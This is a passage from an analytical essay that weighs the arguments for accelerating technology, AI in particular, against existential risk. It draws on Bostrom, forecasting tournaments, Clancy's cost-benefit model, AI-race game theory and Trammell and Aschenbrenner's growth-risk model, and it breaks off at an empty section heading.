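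The experts may be wrong, but anyone who gives a very low estimate of the danger must also allow for mistakes in the reasoning behind it. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes two calculations by American nuclear scientists. During the Second World War, they correctly calculated that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, they predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction, but it did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Bostrom thinks we may count ourselves lucky that they made their mistake in the second calculation and not the first.

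Suppose an accelerationist is 90% sure that Thorstad's criticisms make the danger negligible, and would otherwise put the risk at 10%. Her estimate should then be about 1%. To reach one in a million, she would have to be almost certain that she hadn't overlooked anything.

Someone who weighs the risk can still support acceleration, but only up to a limit. If a catastrophe would do fifty times as much harm as speed would do good, she has to slow down once speed adds more than two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The panel's two forecasts for 2100 differ by eight percentage points. Some of that gap may reflect things that no policy can change, but if two of those points came from a decision to accelerate, and the catastrophe were as bad as she assumed, she would already be at her limit. Her position is coherent, and she can say what would change her mind.

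### Does ignorance justify ignoring the risk?

Some accelerationists would refuse to give a figure. They think nobody can foresee the effects of a new technology, and that forecasts of doom therefore deserve no weight.

There is good evidence that forecasts of existential risk are unreliable. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists debated threats to humanity with "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in short-range forecasting. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. After four months of discussion, and despite incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had changed the other's views much. Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before the Harvard event discussed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, attendees gave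 an average estimate of about 50%, perhaps because worried people are more likely to attend.

But the forecasters' known mistakes about AI don't favour complacency. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave probabilities of just 9.3% and 7.2% to the scores that AI later achieved on two well-known tests, MATH and MMLU. Forecasts also seem to be better than nothing, at least over a few years. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups did substantially better than a comparison group of educated people on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

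Even if the forecasts were worthless, ignoring the danger would mean acting as though its probability were zero, which is an extremely confident forecast. In a 1933 speech, the physicist Ernest Rutherford was similarly confident when he dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Leo Szilard was annoyed by a report of the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out on a walk.

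Someone who can't predict a technology's effects might spread probability over the possible outcomes. Bostrom does this for a technology that lets an ordinary individual kill at least a million people. He suggests that death tolls of a million, ten million, 100 million, a billion and everyone may be roughly equally likely. The chance of a billion or more deaths is then two in five. If he had treated every number of deaths up to eight billion as equally likely, the chance would have been about seven in eight. Ignorance alone gives us no reason to prefer either method, so it doesn't justify a precise probability, and certainly not zero.

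A subtler argument is that unknown harms and unknown benefits cancel out. If acceleration is as likely to prevent a catastrophe nobody has thought of as to cause one, perhaps people should judge it by its foreseeable effects, such as new medicines. That is reasonable for dangers nobody has imagined, but it doesn't work as well for an engineered virus, because people can already describe how certain research would make one easier to produce. The argument also removes much of the case for hurry, because Andreessen's 50 billion people are as much a forecast as the end of the world is.

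Uncertainty about the future can count against the benefits of technology more than the dangers, because the benefits may take longer to arrive. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends stop being informative. He estimates that a scientific discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to spread around the world, while much more dangerous bioweapons may be only about 15 years away. On these assumptions, the chance that past trends still apply is 74% when the danger arrives, but only 22% when the average benefit does. The result would be different for a new AI product, which can reach hundreds of millions of people in months. Still, anyone who dismisses long-range forecasts of danger as unreliable should apply the same doubt to long-range forecasts of benefits.

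### Will trial and error correct the mistakes?

The founders of e/acc also have a reason to think society doesn't need such forecasts. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they argue that competition finds and corrects mistakes better than any central authority could. They cite Fisher's theorem of natural selection, which they state as the principle that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members.

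Suppose half of an industry's capital belongs to firms that grow by 2% a year and half to firms that grow by 6%. The average growth rate is 4%. After a year, the faster firms own slightly more than half of the capital, so the average has risen by about 0.04 percentage points even though no firm is growing faster. If every firm had grown by 4%, the average would have stayed the same.

If a firm with a share s of the capital grows at rate g, and the average growth rate is a, the firm's share changes at the rate s(g − a). Multiplying this by g and adding up over all firms gives the rate at which the average changes. It equals the sum of s(g − a)², which is the variance of the growth rates.

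Jezos and bayeslord conclude that a society should preserve variety. When a new technology appears, many firms can try different uses for it, and money flows to whatever works. A regulator has to rely on information that loses accuracy as it moves up a hierarchy, and on a model simple enough for officials to understand. Even total surveillance wouldn't remove the need for a simple model. If the people at the top are corrupt, their mistakes affect everyone below them. Regulation also makes firms more alike, which slows adaptation.

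This plausibly explains why markets are often better than planners at finding uses for inventions. But selection works by removing failures and leaving successes, so it requires survivors. When a badly run airline goes bankrupt, its passengers switch to a better one. If a laboratory releases a virus that kills everyone, no competitor is left to replace it. In such cases, variety may increase the danger. If each of 100 laboratories runs an independent 0.1% risk of ending civilisation, the chance that at least one does so is about 9.5%.

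Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. There may also be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," he writes. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing and international cooperation become far more effective than they are now. (By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output for over a decade. That needn't be an existential catastrophe.)

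In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made nuclear bombs by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Most people would never have used one. But with millions of people able to build a bomb, the few who acted out of hatred, delusion or curiosity would have been enough to destroy hundreds of cities. In fact, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. That difficulty was a lucky fact of physics, not a result of competition between firms.

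Competition may also spread a dangerous technology because it is profitable. Bostrom imagines one that saves each user a small part of their yearly income but devastates civilisation if half the world uses it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might tempt that many people. In Fisher's terms, the users are fitter than everyone else, so average fitness would keep rising until civilisation collapsed.

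Accelerationists reasonably reply that preventing the danger may do more harm than the danger itself. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, everybody wears a tag around the neck that continuously uploads video and sound for AI to inspect. He calculates that, at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's output. A corrupt government with that much control might never lose power, and Bostrom says almost nothing about such drawbacks. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, written before Bostrom's article came out, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

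Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also suggests more modest precautions, such as background checks in certain laboratories and leaving DNA manufacture to a few closely monitored companies. In any case, someone who rejects surveillance because it could lead to permanent tyranny is, like Verdon, weighing one danger against another.

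Societies learn from disasters that leave survivors. Clancy notes that American funding for research on a disease roughly follows the number of deaths it causes, and that funding for infectious diseases rose sharply in response to AIDS. About 5% of new academic papers published after May 2020 were about Covid-19. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel expected smaller AI disasters to lead to protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity. This is the best evidence for self-correction, although much of the correction came, or would come, from governments.

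### What does a good record prove?

No civilisation seems to have destroyed itself with its own inventions so far. Bostrom says of this record, "We have just been lucky." Whether or not he is right, the record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because if humanity had gone extinct, nobody would be here to notice. Similarly, everyone at a reunion of bomb-disposal officers has survived the work, however dangerous it was.

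Imagine a safe universe where all 1,000 civilisations survive, and a dangerous one where 500 of 1,000 destroy themselves. Every historian in both will find that her own civilisation has survived. She might reason that she is more likely to be in the safe universe because it has twice as many surviving civilisations. Philosophers disagree about whether this inference is sound. Even if it is, it only raises the probability that she is in the safe universe from one half to two thirds.

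Smaller accidents and near misses are more informative than catastrophes that kill everyone, because people survive to study them. There were a worrying number of near misses during the Cold War, when the two superpowers together had as many as 70,000 nuclear warheads. Scholars still dispute how much luck helped to avoid a war. A good safety record with old inventions is also weak evidence that a new kind of technology, such as an AI that can do research without human help, will be safe.

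### Clancy's attempt to measure the trade-off

Many arguments about acceleration assume that the benefits are larger than the dangers, or the reverse. Clancy, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to measure both. He compared the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. The pause eventually leaves people slightly poorer and less healthy than they would have been, but it delays by a year what he calls the "time of perils", when advances in biology allow small groups to design viruses much deadlier than natural ones. He leaves out the dangers of AI itself, because companies are driving its progress largely outside the academic system he studies.

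Clancy introduces the calculation with a parent who wants the lives of a child and a grandchild to go well. The child will be born just as the time of perils begins. An extra year of science adds a year of danger, which raises the probability that the child dies by d. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes.

The benefits go to the grandchild. Clancy estimates that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25%, which he converts into a gain of about 0.125% in lifetime welfare. He also credits science with a little over half of the usual yearly rise in life expectancy, which adds another 0.261%. The extra year of science is therefore worthwhile if 2d is less than 0.386%, or d is less than about 0.19%. His more detailed models of the world's population give break-even values of d between 0.13% and 0.15%.

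Clancy estimated the actual danger from the answers that up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts gave in the forecasting tournament. The superforecasters' answers imply that the time of perils will add 0.0021 percentage points to each person's yearly risk of death, and the experts' answers imply 0.0385. For comparison, Covid-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021. Both estimates are well below the break-even point. Even with the experts' estimate, in his more realistic model, a dollar spent on science does 48 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year.

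The possibility of extinction can reverse this result. Clancy measures the value of the future in years of the present world's total welfare, and calculates how high that value must be for a pause to be the better choice.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Added yearly risk of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | about 19,000 to 91,000 years | about 95 to 470 years |

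The ranges reflect different models of how science affects health. On the experts' figures, anyone who expects a few more centuries like the present should probably favour the pause. On the superforecasters' figures, science looks like a good bet for most people, but perhaps not for Andreessen. Fifty billion people who were no better off than people today would produce 19,000 years' worth of the present world's welfare in about 3,000 years, and 91,000 years' worth in about 15,000. If he expects such a population to last longer than that, then under Clancy's model he should accept the pause even on the superforecasters' figures, because the larger the future he expects, the more he stands to lose.

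Clancy favours faster science. He thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, partly because pessimism seems to be a general trait. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid strike, would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Clancy also cites an older exercise in which experts seem to have overestimated the number of biological attacks.

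More recent evidence weakens this preference. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters also underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, which matters here because Clancy expects AI to make bioweapons easier to build. Still, a few years of results can't settle which group is right about the rest of the century.

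Even if the experts are right, Clancy sees a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, and a 50% chance that faster science would also bring protection sooner. He therefore puts the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk at about 6%. But 6% of the experts' extinction figure is 0.0014% a year, about nine times the superforecasters' entire estimate. The possibility that faster science reduces the danger would offset some of this. Clancy acknowledges that a small chance of a sufficiently large loss could outweigh the benefits, but he is reluctant to apply his model so far beyond historical experience. He recommends promoting faster science and reducing its risks as two largely separate goals.

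## Does the danger stop mattering if nobody can halt the technology?

Someone can accept that AI may cause a catastrophe and still see no point in slowing it down if they think somebody will build it anyway. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), made this argument in four steps in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

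1. Humanity has no shared view of how to run the world, and no government or organisation that could impose one.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every field.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably take over from humanity as it is now. (He also thinks people should be proud of this, which is a separate claim.)

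None of the steps has a date. Sutton has put the chance of something resembling human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. He also told Patel that the succession could go well or badly, and that people should try to make the future good. So even if Sutton is right that the succession will happen, he leaves open when it will happen and how it will turn out.

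*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes a broader claim on behalf of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. The paper's main evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Spain and the Aztec empire both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and standing armies, though they had developed separately for over 10,000 years.

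In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that societies also diverge. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but never used wheels for transport, though some built excellent roads. *No True Scotland* collects more such cases from premodern societies. These cases are evidence against the claim that every society develops the same things in the same order, but they are weak evidence about AI, because today's laboratories read each other's papers and compete for the same customers.

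Gray would have invented the telephone if Bell hadn't, which shows that one inventor is replaceable. It doesn't show that a rule binding both of them would have failed, and the same is true of a rule binding all AI laboratories. Whether anyone could make such a rule depends on Sutton's first step, which describes the world today. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects to Mechanize's argument on these grounds. Humanity is not very good at acting together now, but it may improve, and a civilisation that could act deliberately could also choose which technologies to develop.

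### What follows if it will come anyway

Barnett and his co-founders end their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks this shows they don't really believe their cause is inevitable, since people who did wouldn't need to recruit for it. That doesn't quite follow, because someone can hasten an event that is bound to happen, as a doctor does when she induces labour. But she can do so only because the date isn't fixed, and Barnett and his co-founders concede that delay and regulation may be possible.

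If nobody could change the pace of progress, campaigning for speed would be as pointless as campaigning for caution. If people can change it, they can slow it down as well as speed it up. If an engineer would bring full automation forward by a month by joining Mechanize, working elsewhere would leave it a month later. Similarly, Sutton would have little reason to argue against letters calling for a pause and limits on computing power if such measures couldn't work.

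Speeding up is still easier than slowing down in one respect, because a single laboratory can push the frontier forward alone, while holding it back takes all the leading ones. If a laboratory six months ahead of everyone else stops, it delays the technology by six months at most. That is a good reason not to expect too much from one company's pause, but the value of six months depends on what people do with them. A town that can't stop a flood still benefits if the water arrives a few days later, because it can use the time to move people to higher ground.

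The danger would matter less if nothing anyone did could change its probability, but it would still affect the best timing. Suppose that AI is certain to arrive and has a fixed chance p of ending civilisation, however carefully people prepare. A year before its arrival is worth 1, a year after a successful arrival is worth 2, and a year after a catastrophe is worth nothing. Bringing the arrival forward by a year, with nothing else changed, replaces a year worth 1 with a year whose expected value is 2(1 − p). If p is 30%, the new year is worth 1.4, so an earlier arrival is better. If p is 60%, it is worth only 0.8, so it is better to delay the arrival for as long as possible. An accelerationist who is sure that AI is coming therefore still needs to know how dangerous it is.

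### Has restraint ever worked?

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for riskier experiments, while still deferring the most dangerous ones. The American government issued guidelines the following year. Genetic engineering still became a large industry, but it arrived later and with precautions it would otherwise have lacked. The biologists had an easier task than AI companies would have, because there were few of them and most weren't yet competing for customers.

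Human cloning is a case of longer restraint. Barnett and colleagues admit that it looks like a real counterexample, but point out that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. They think efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet.

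They also count nuclear weapons as a failure of restraint, but the record is mixed. More than eighty years after the first test, only nine countries have these weapons, although many others could have built them.

Drago complains that this theory is unfalsifiable. If a society forgoes a technology, a determinist can always reply that the technology's advantage must not have been decisive. His best example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal. It shows that people can speed up the development of a safer substitute, but not that they can refuse a technology that would give them power over their rivals. Advanced AI may well be such a technology, so the decision to forgo cloning is only weak evidence that people could forgo AI.

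These cases suggest that governments find it harder to control ideas and designs than scarce materials. AI has features of both. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, but training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect better chips and algorithms to eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary. Restraint is therefore more likely to delay advanced AI than to prevent it permanently. A delay may be enough for someone whose worry is a lack of preparation.

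### The argument from rivals

The strongest reason to think restraint will fail is competition. A country that holds back may lose to one that doesn't, and many people think that would be worse than the risks of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Andreessen's claim that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance".

They find four assumptions behind the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. These are that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first will be able to dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who controls it first, and that some rival is already racing or will be. They illustrate the resulting choice with a table. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your rival's, and only the ranking of the numbers matters.

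| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing gets you 4 instead of 3 if your rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if your rival races, so it is your best choice either way. Your rival can reason the same way. So you both race and get 2 each, when you could have had 3 each if you had both held back.

The result is collective self-defeat in Parfit's sense. He thinks a theory can fail in this way when three conditions hold: it gives different people different aims, success depends partly on what others do, and nobody's choice affects anybody else's. On an overfished sea, for example, each fisherman does better by trying to catch more, whatever the others do, but they all end up with less than if everyone had held back. None of them has made a mistake, so teaching them to be more rational wouldn't help. They need a quota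 or a different attitude to one another. Parfit considers such problems one of the chief reasons why people need politics and morality as well as free markets, which is a difficulty for a movement that wants to leave the development of AI to markets.

The first condition matters most for accelerationists who say they want what is best for civilisation. The two payoffs add up to 6 if both sides hold back and to 4 in every other case. Someone who cares only about the total never does better by racing, even when the rival races. To defend racing, she has to add that the world would be much better off if one side won than if the other did. She may be right, but that is a judgement about governments, and it gives her no reason to want both to go faster.

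The third condition often fails between great powers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one country races, its rival becomes more likely to race too. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the loser, who might steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres. And they think a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1.

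They say racing no longer dominates on these numbers, but holding back is still never better than racing if the rival's choice is fixed. It gets you the same 3 if the rival holds back, and 0 instead of 1 if the rival races. If your rival will race with a probability of 60% whatever you do, racing gets you 1.8 on average and holding back gets you 1.2. The case for holding back depends on your choice influencing your rival's. If your rival races with a probability of 90% when you race but only 30% when you hold back, racing gets you 1.2 on average and holding back gets you 2.1.

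An experiment gives this idea some support. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers for a game lasting at least five rounds. In each round a player could move one step safely, or one and a half steps unsafely for a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had, and those who had fallen behind chose it more than those in front. However, these findings were exploratory, and the preregistered hypotheses failed. People behaved no more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with one of 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

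Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way and cited research that found little evidence that China was racing. If they were right, American policymakers who assumed China was racing could have helped to start a race.

### How rivalry changes the risk

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how much safety competitors will give up to win. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster at 0. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as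 a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

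se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. With two teams at maximum enmity (e = 1) and µ = 0.5, safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. That chance rises to 90% with five such teams, and falls to 50% with two teams that are half as hostile. If capability matters much more than corner-cutting, so that µ is 2, two teams take full precautions even at maximum enmity. Competition therefore makes recklessness rational only when cutting corners gives a team an advantage and the teams strongly dislike seeing each other succeed.

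In this model, disaster is more likely when teams have information about capabilities. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 0.5, the chance rises from 75% to about 83%, whether each team knows only its own capability or everyone's. Teams that know they are weak make up for it by taking risks, and a leader with a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

The teams in that model choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is in a middle range, they may settle into either racing or keeping pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, a policy of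 always racing is no longer stable, because each firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't.

In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate is constant whenever the technology is ahead of safety research. Suppose a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety research moves at half that speed. If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe pace, their profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster, which is half the difference between 20% and 10%. The lower threshold for the hazard rate is therefore 5% a year, and the upper one is half of 20%, or 10% a year. At a hazard rate of 4%, both firms would race, even though ten years of racing would give them about a one-in-three chance of disaster. The firms in the model care only about their own profits. If they also cared about everyone else's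 losses, they would hold back at a lower hazard rate.

Unlike in the earlier model, openness helps here. A firm that can see what its rival is doing can respond if the rival breaks away, and the prospect of that response deters both from doing so. If firms hide their most capable systems for long enough, the temptation to break away can become too strong. Fudenberg and Koh's model probably better fits companies that compete in the market every month, and Armstrong and colleagues' model a secret race for a single prize.

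*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about a winner-takes-all race that is already under way. Waiting normally protects a company from the consequences of its own mistakes. But if a rival's AI destroys the world, the company that waited is destroyed too. The loss from catastrophe therefore counts against both deploying and waiting, and cancels out. That leaves only the prize to affect the decision, so both sides hurry, even when the venture as a whole does each of them more harm than good.

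The danger cancels out only if a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not you hurry. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to you, losing is worth 2, and a catastrophe costs D. If you wait, your rival deploys with a 30% chance of catastrophe, and your expected payoff is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3D. If you hurry, you deploy first but raise the chance to 50%, and your expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5D. Hurrying is better if D is less than 18 and waiting is better if it is more, so a large enough catastrophe does deter someone whose own haste adds to the danger. Tan also finds that policies that share the prize with the loser, or make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the harm, could remove the incentive to rush.

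### What a rival can justify

Suppose that the race ends with your side's victory, your rival's victory or a catastrophe. Compared with your own victory, your rival's is worse by W and a catastrophe is worse by L. If racing lowers your rival's chance of winning by k and raises the chance of catastrophe by a, it is worthwhile when

kW > aL.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that rivalry could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. If racing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe and cuts the rival's chance of winning by 30 points, it makes sense only if the rival's victory would be more than a third as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who expects the rival to impose a permanent worldwide tyranny could reasonably believe that. It is much harder to believe if the rival would get richer and bully other countries for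 a few decades, particularly on the impersonal view, which counts all the future lives that extinction would prevent.

If nobody can halt the technology because a rival would build it anyway, a country has reason to stay ahead of that rival, but not necessarily to go as fast as possible. A country with a year's lead can spend six months of it on safety tests and still be in front. It can also protect its lead without speeding up, by guarding its models against theft. If both sides could verify an agreement to slow down equally, someone who wanted speed only because of the rival would have no reason to refuse it.

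## Could faster progress make extinction less likely?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress usually makes catastrophe less likely over the long run. Critics of acceleration usually assume that it makes catastrophe more likely or, at best, makes no difference. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right, even someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and not about prosperity, should often want technology to advance faster.

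### Less time in danger

The chance that civilisation never suffers an existential catastrophe is

S = exp(−X),

where X is the cumulative risk. Suppose that the hazard rate is 0.2% a year, and that after another century of progress technology will make civilisation safe for good. X is then 100 × 0.002, or 0.2, and the chance of survival is about 82%. If progress goes twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts only 50 years, X falls to 0.1, and the chance of survival rises to about 90%.

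Trammell and Aschenbrenner get the general result by adding up the risk by level of technology instead of by year. Let δ(A) be the hazard rate when technology is at level A, and V(A) the speed at which technology is advancing at that level. Civilisation spends 1/V(A) years on each unit of progress there, so

X = ∫ δ(A) / V(A) dA,

where the integral adds up the risk at every level that technology passes through. Greater speed at any level shortens the stay there and makes X smaller, provided that the danger depends only on the level reached.

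This remains true even if the next levels are more dangerous than the present one. Imagine three stages that each take 50 years at the normal pace, with hazard rates of 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.1% a year, followed by permanent safety. A civilisation has a 74% chance of surviving all three at the normal pace and an 86% chance at twice that pace. But after the first 50 years, the slow civilisation has a 95% chance of having survived and the fast one 88%, because the fast one has already been through the worst stage. Anyone who compared them only at that date would wrongly conclude that moving faster had lowered the chance of getting through all three stages.

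If civilisation instead stays permanently at a level with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, it has about a 14% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a one in 500 million chance of lasting 10,000. Any constant hazard rate above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might well be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again. If this kept happening, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe. Aschenbrenner summarises the argument in *The Risks of Stagnation*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

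Holding back one technology doesn't stop the rest of the world from changing. The post *safe stasis fallacy* cites an example from Lewis Anslow. Campaigners against nuclear power delayed reactors, but demand for electricity kept growing, so power companies burned more coal.

The argument against standing still for ever applies much less to a pause. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by about 1% of its value. A pause that made a dangerous technology substantially safer could easily be worth that added risk.

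Faster progress also can't save a civilisation whose hazard rate never falls towards zero. But in some intermediate cases, the pace of progress determines whether long-term survival is possible. Suppose that the hazard rate starts at 1% a year and halves whenever technology doubles. If technology improves by the same amount every year, the hazard rate falls too slowly, so X grows without limit and eventual extinction is certain. If technology instead grows by 2% a year, X is about 0.5 and the chance of survival is about 60%.

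### Dangers that come with each invention

All this concerns state risk, whereas transition risk comes with each new technology. Suppose that people have to make ten inventions, each with a 2% chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving them all is 0.98^10, or about 82%, whether the inventions take a century or a decade. But haste might double the risk of each one, for instance because researchers skip tests. The table compares the chances of survival.

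| Source of the danger | Normal speed | Twice the speed | Permanent standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a year for a century's worth of progress, then safety | 82% | 90% | 0% |
| Ten inventions at 2% each | 82% | 82% | 100% |
| Ten inventions, each twice as risky if rushed | 82% | 66% | 100% |

Aschenbrenner presented a first draft of the argument, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader there compared the problem to deciding whether to walk or run through rain. Running reduces the time spent getting wet, but if the raindrops hung motionless in the air, a person would hit the same number at any speed.

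Trammell replied that most of the present hazard rate probably comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. He suggested that if the rate is now 1% a century, halting growth might lower it only to 0.8%. He added that much higher estimates for this century mostly reflect technologies not yet developed. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a standstill would be safe, but at 1% a century, a ten-year delay adds only about a tenth of a percentage point of risk. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it made the coming technologies even slightly safer.

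Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model of transition risk makes the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Faster progress reduces cumulative risk if ζ is less than 1, does not change it if ζ is 1 (the second row of the table), and increases it if ζ is more than 1 (the third row, where ζ is 2). Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that, without any change in policy, faster progress could either raise or lower the risk.

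Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) state their conclusion differently from their December 2024 version, which called the supposed trade-off between growth and survival "typically illusory" and said that concern for survival should typically motivate faster development. The December 2025 version instead describes a "risk-minimizing technology growth rate", which is typically positive "and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth brings more consumption and less cumulative risk. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business blog, explains that the safest rate can be finite if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

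Suppose that at today's speed the time spent at dangerous levels contributes 0.2 to cumulative risk, and risky inventions contribute 0.05. Doubling the speed halves the first figure and, if ζ is 2, doubles the second. The chance of survival is then 78% at today's speed, 82% at twice that speed, 78% at four times, and 59% at ten times. Someone who weighed the risk would accelerate only up to a point, but a follower of unconditional acceleration would continue past the safest speed.

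### Why Ord reaches a different answer

Ord's argument about self-inflicted endings reaches a different conclusion because it starts from a different assumption. Ord supposes that humanity is bound to destroy itself on reaching a certain stage, so faster progress only brings the end forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that each year spent at a stage carries some chance of catastrophe, so a civilisation may survive if it moves through quickly.

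Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how likely civilisation is to survive for ever, while Ord adds up the value of the years it survives. If catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, speed can't worsen the odds of surviving for ever, but it can make civilisation end many years sooner. A civilisation that stands still at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year will last 1,000 years on average. If it advances quickly to a level where the rate is 0.5% and stays there, it will last about 200. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in this way.

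Both arguments can be correct, and the dispute is about which kind of danger people face. Neither the accelerationist's point that progress has made life better nor the critic's point that the next technology is more dangerous than the last settles that dispute.

### Would a richer world pay to be safe?

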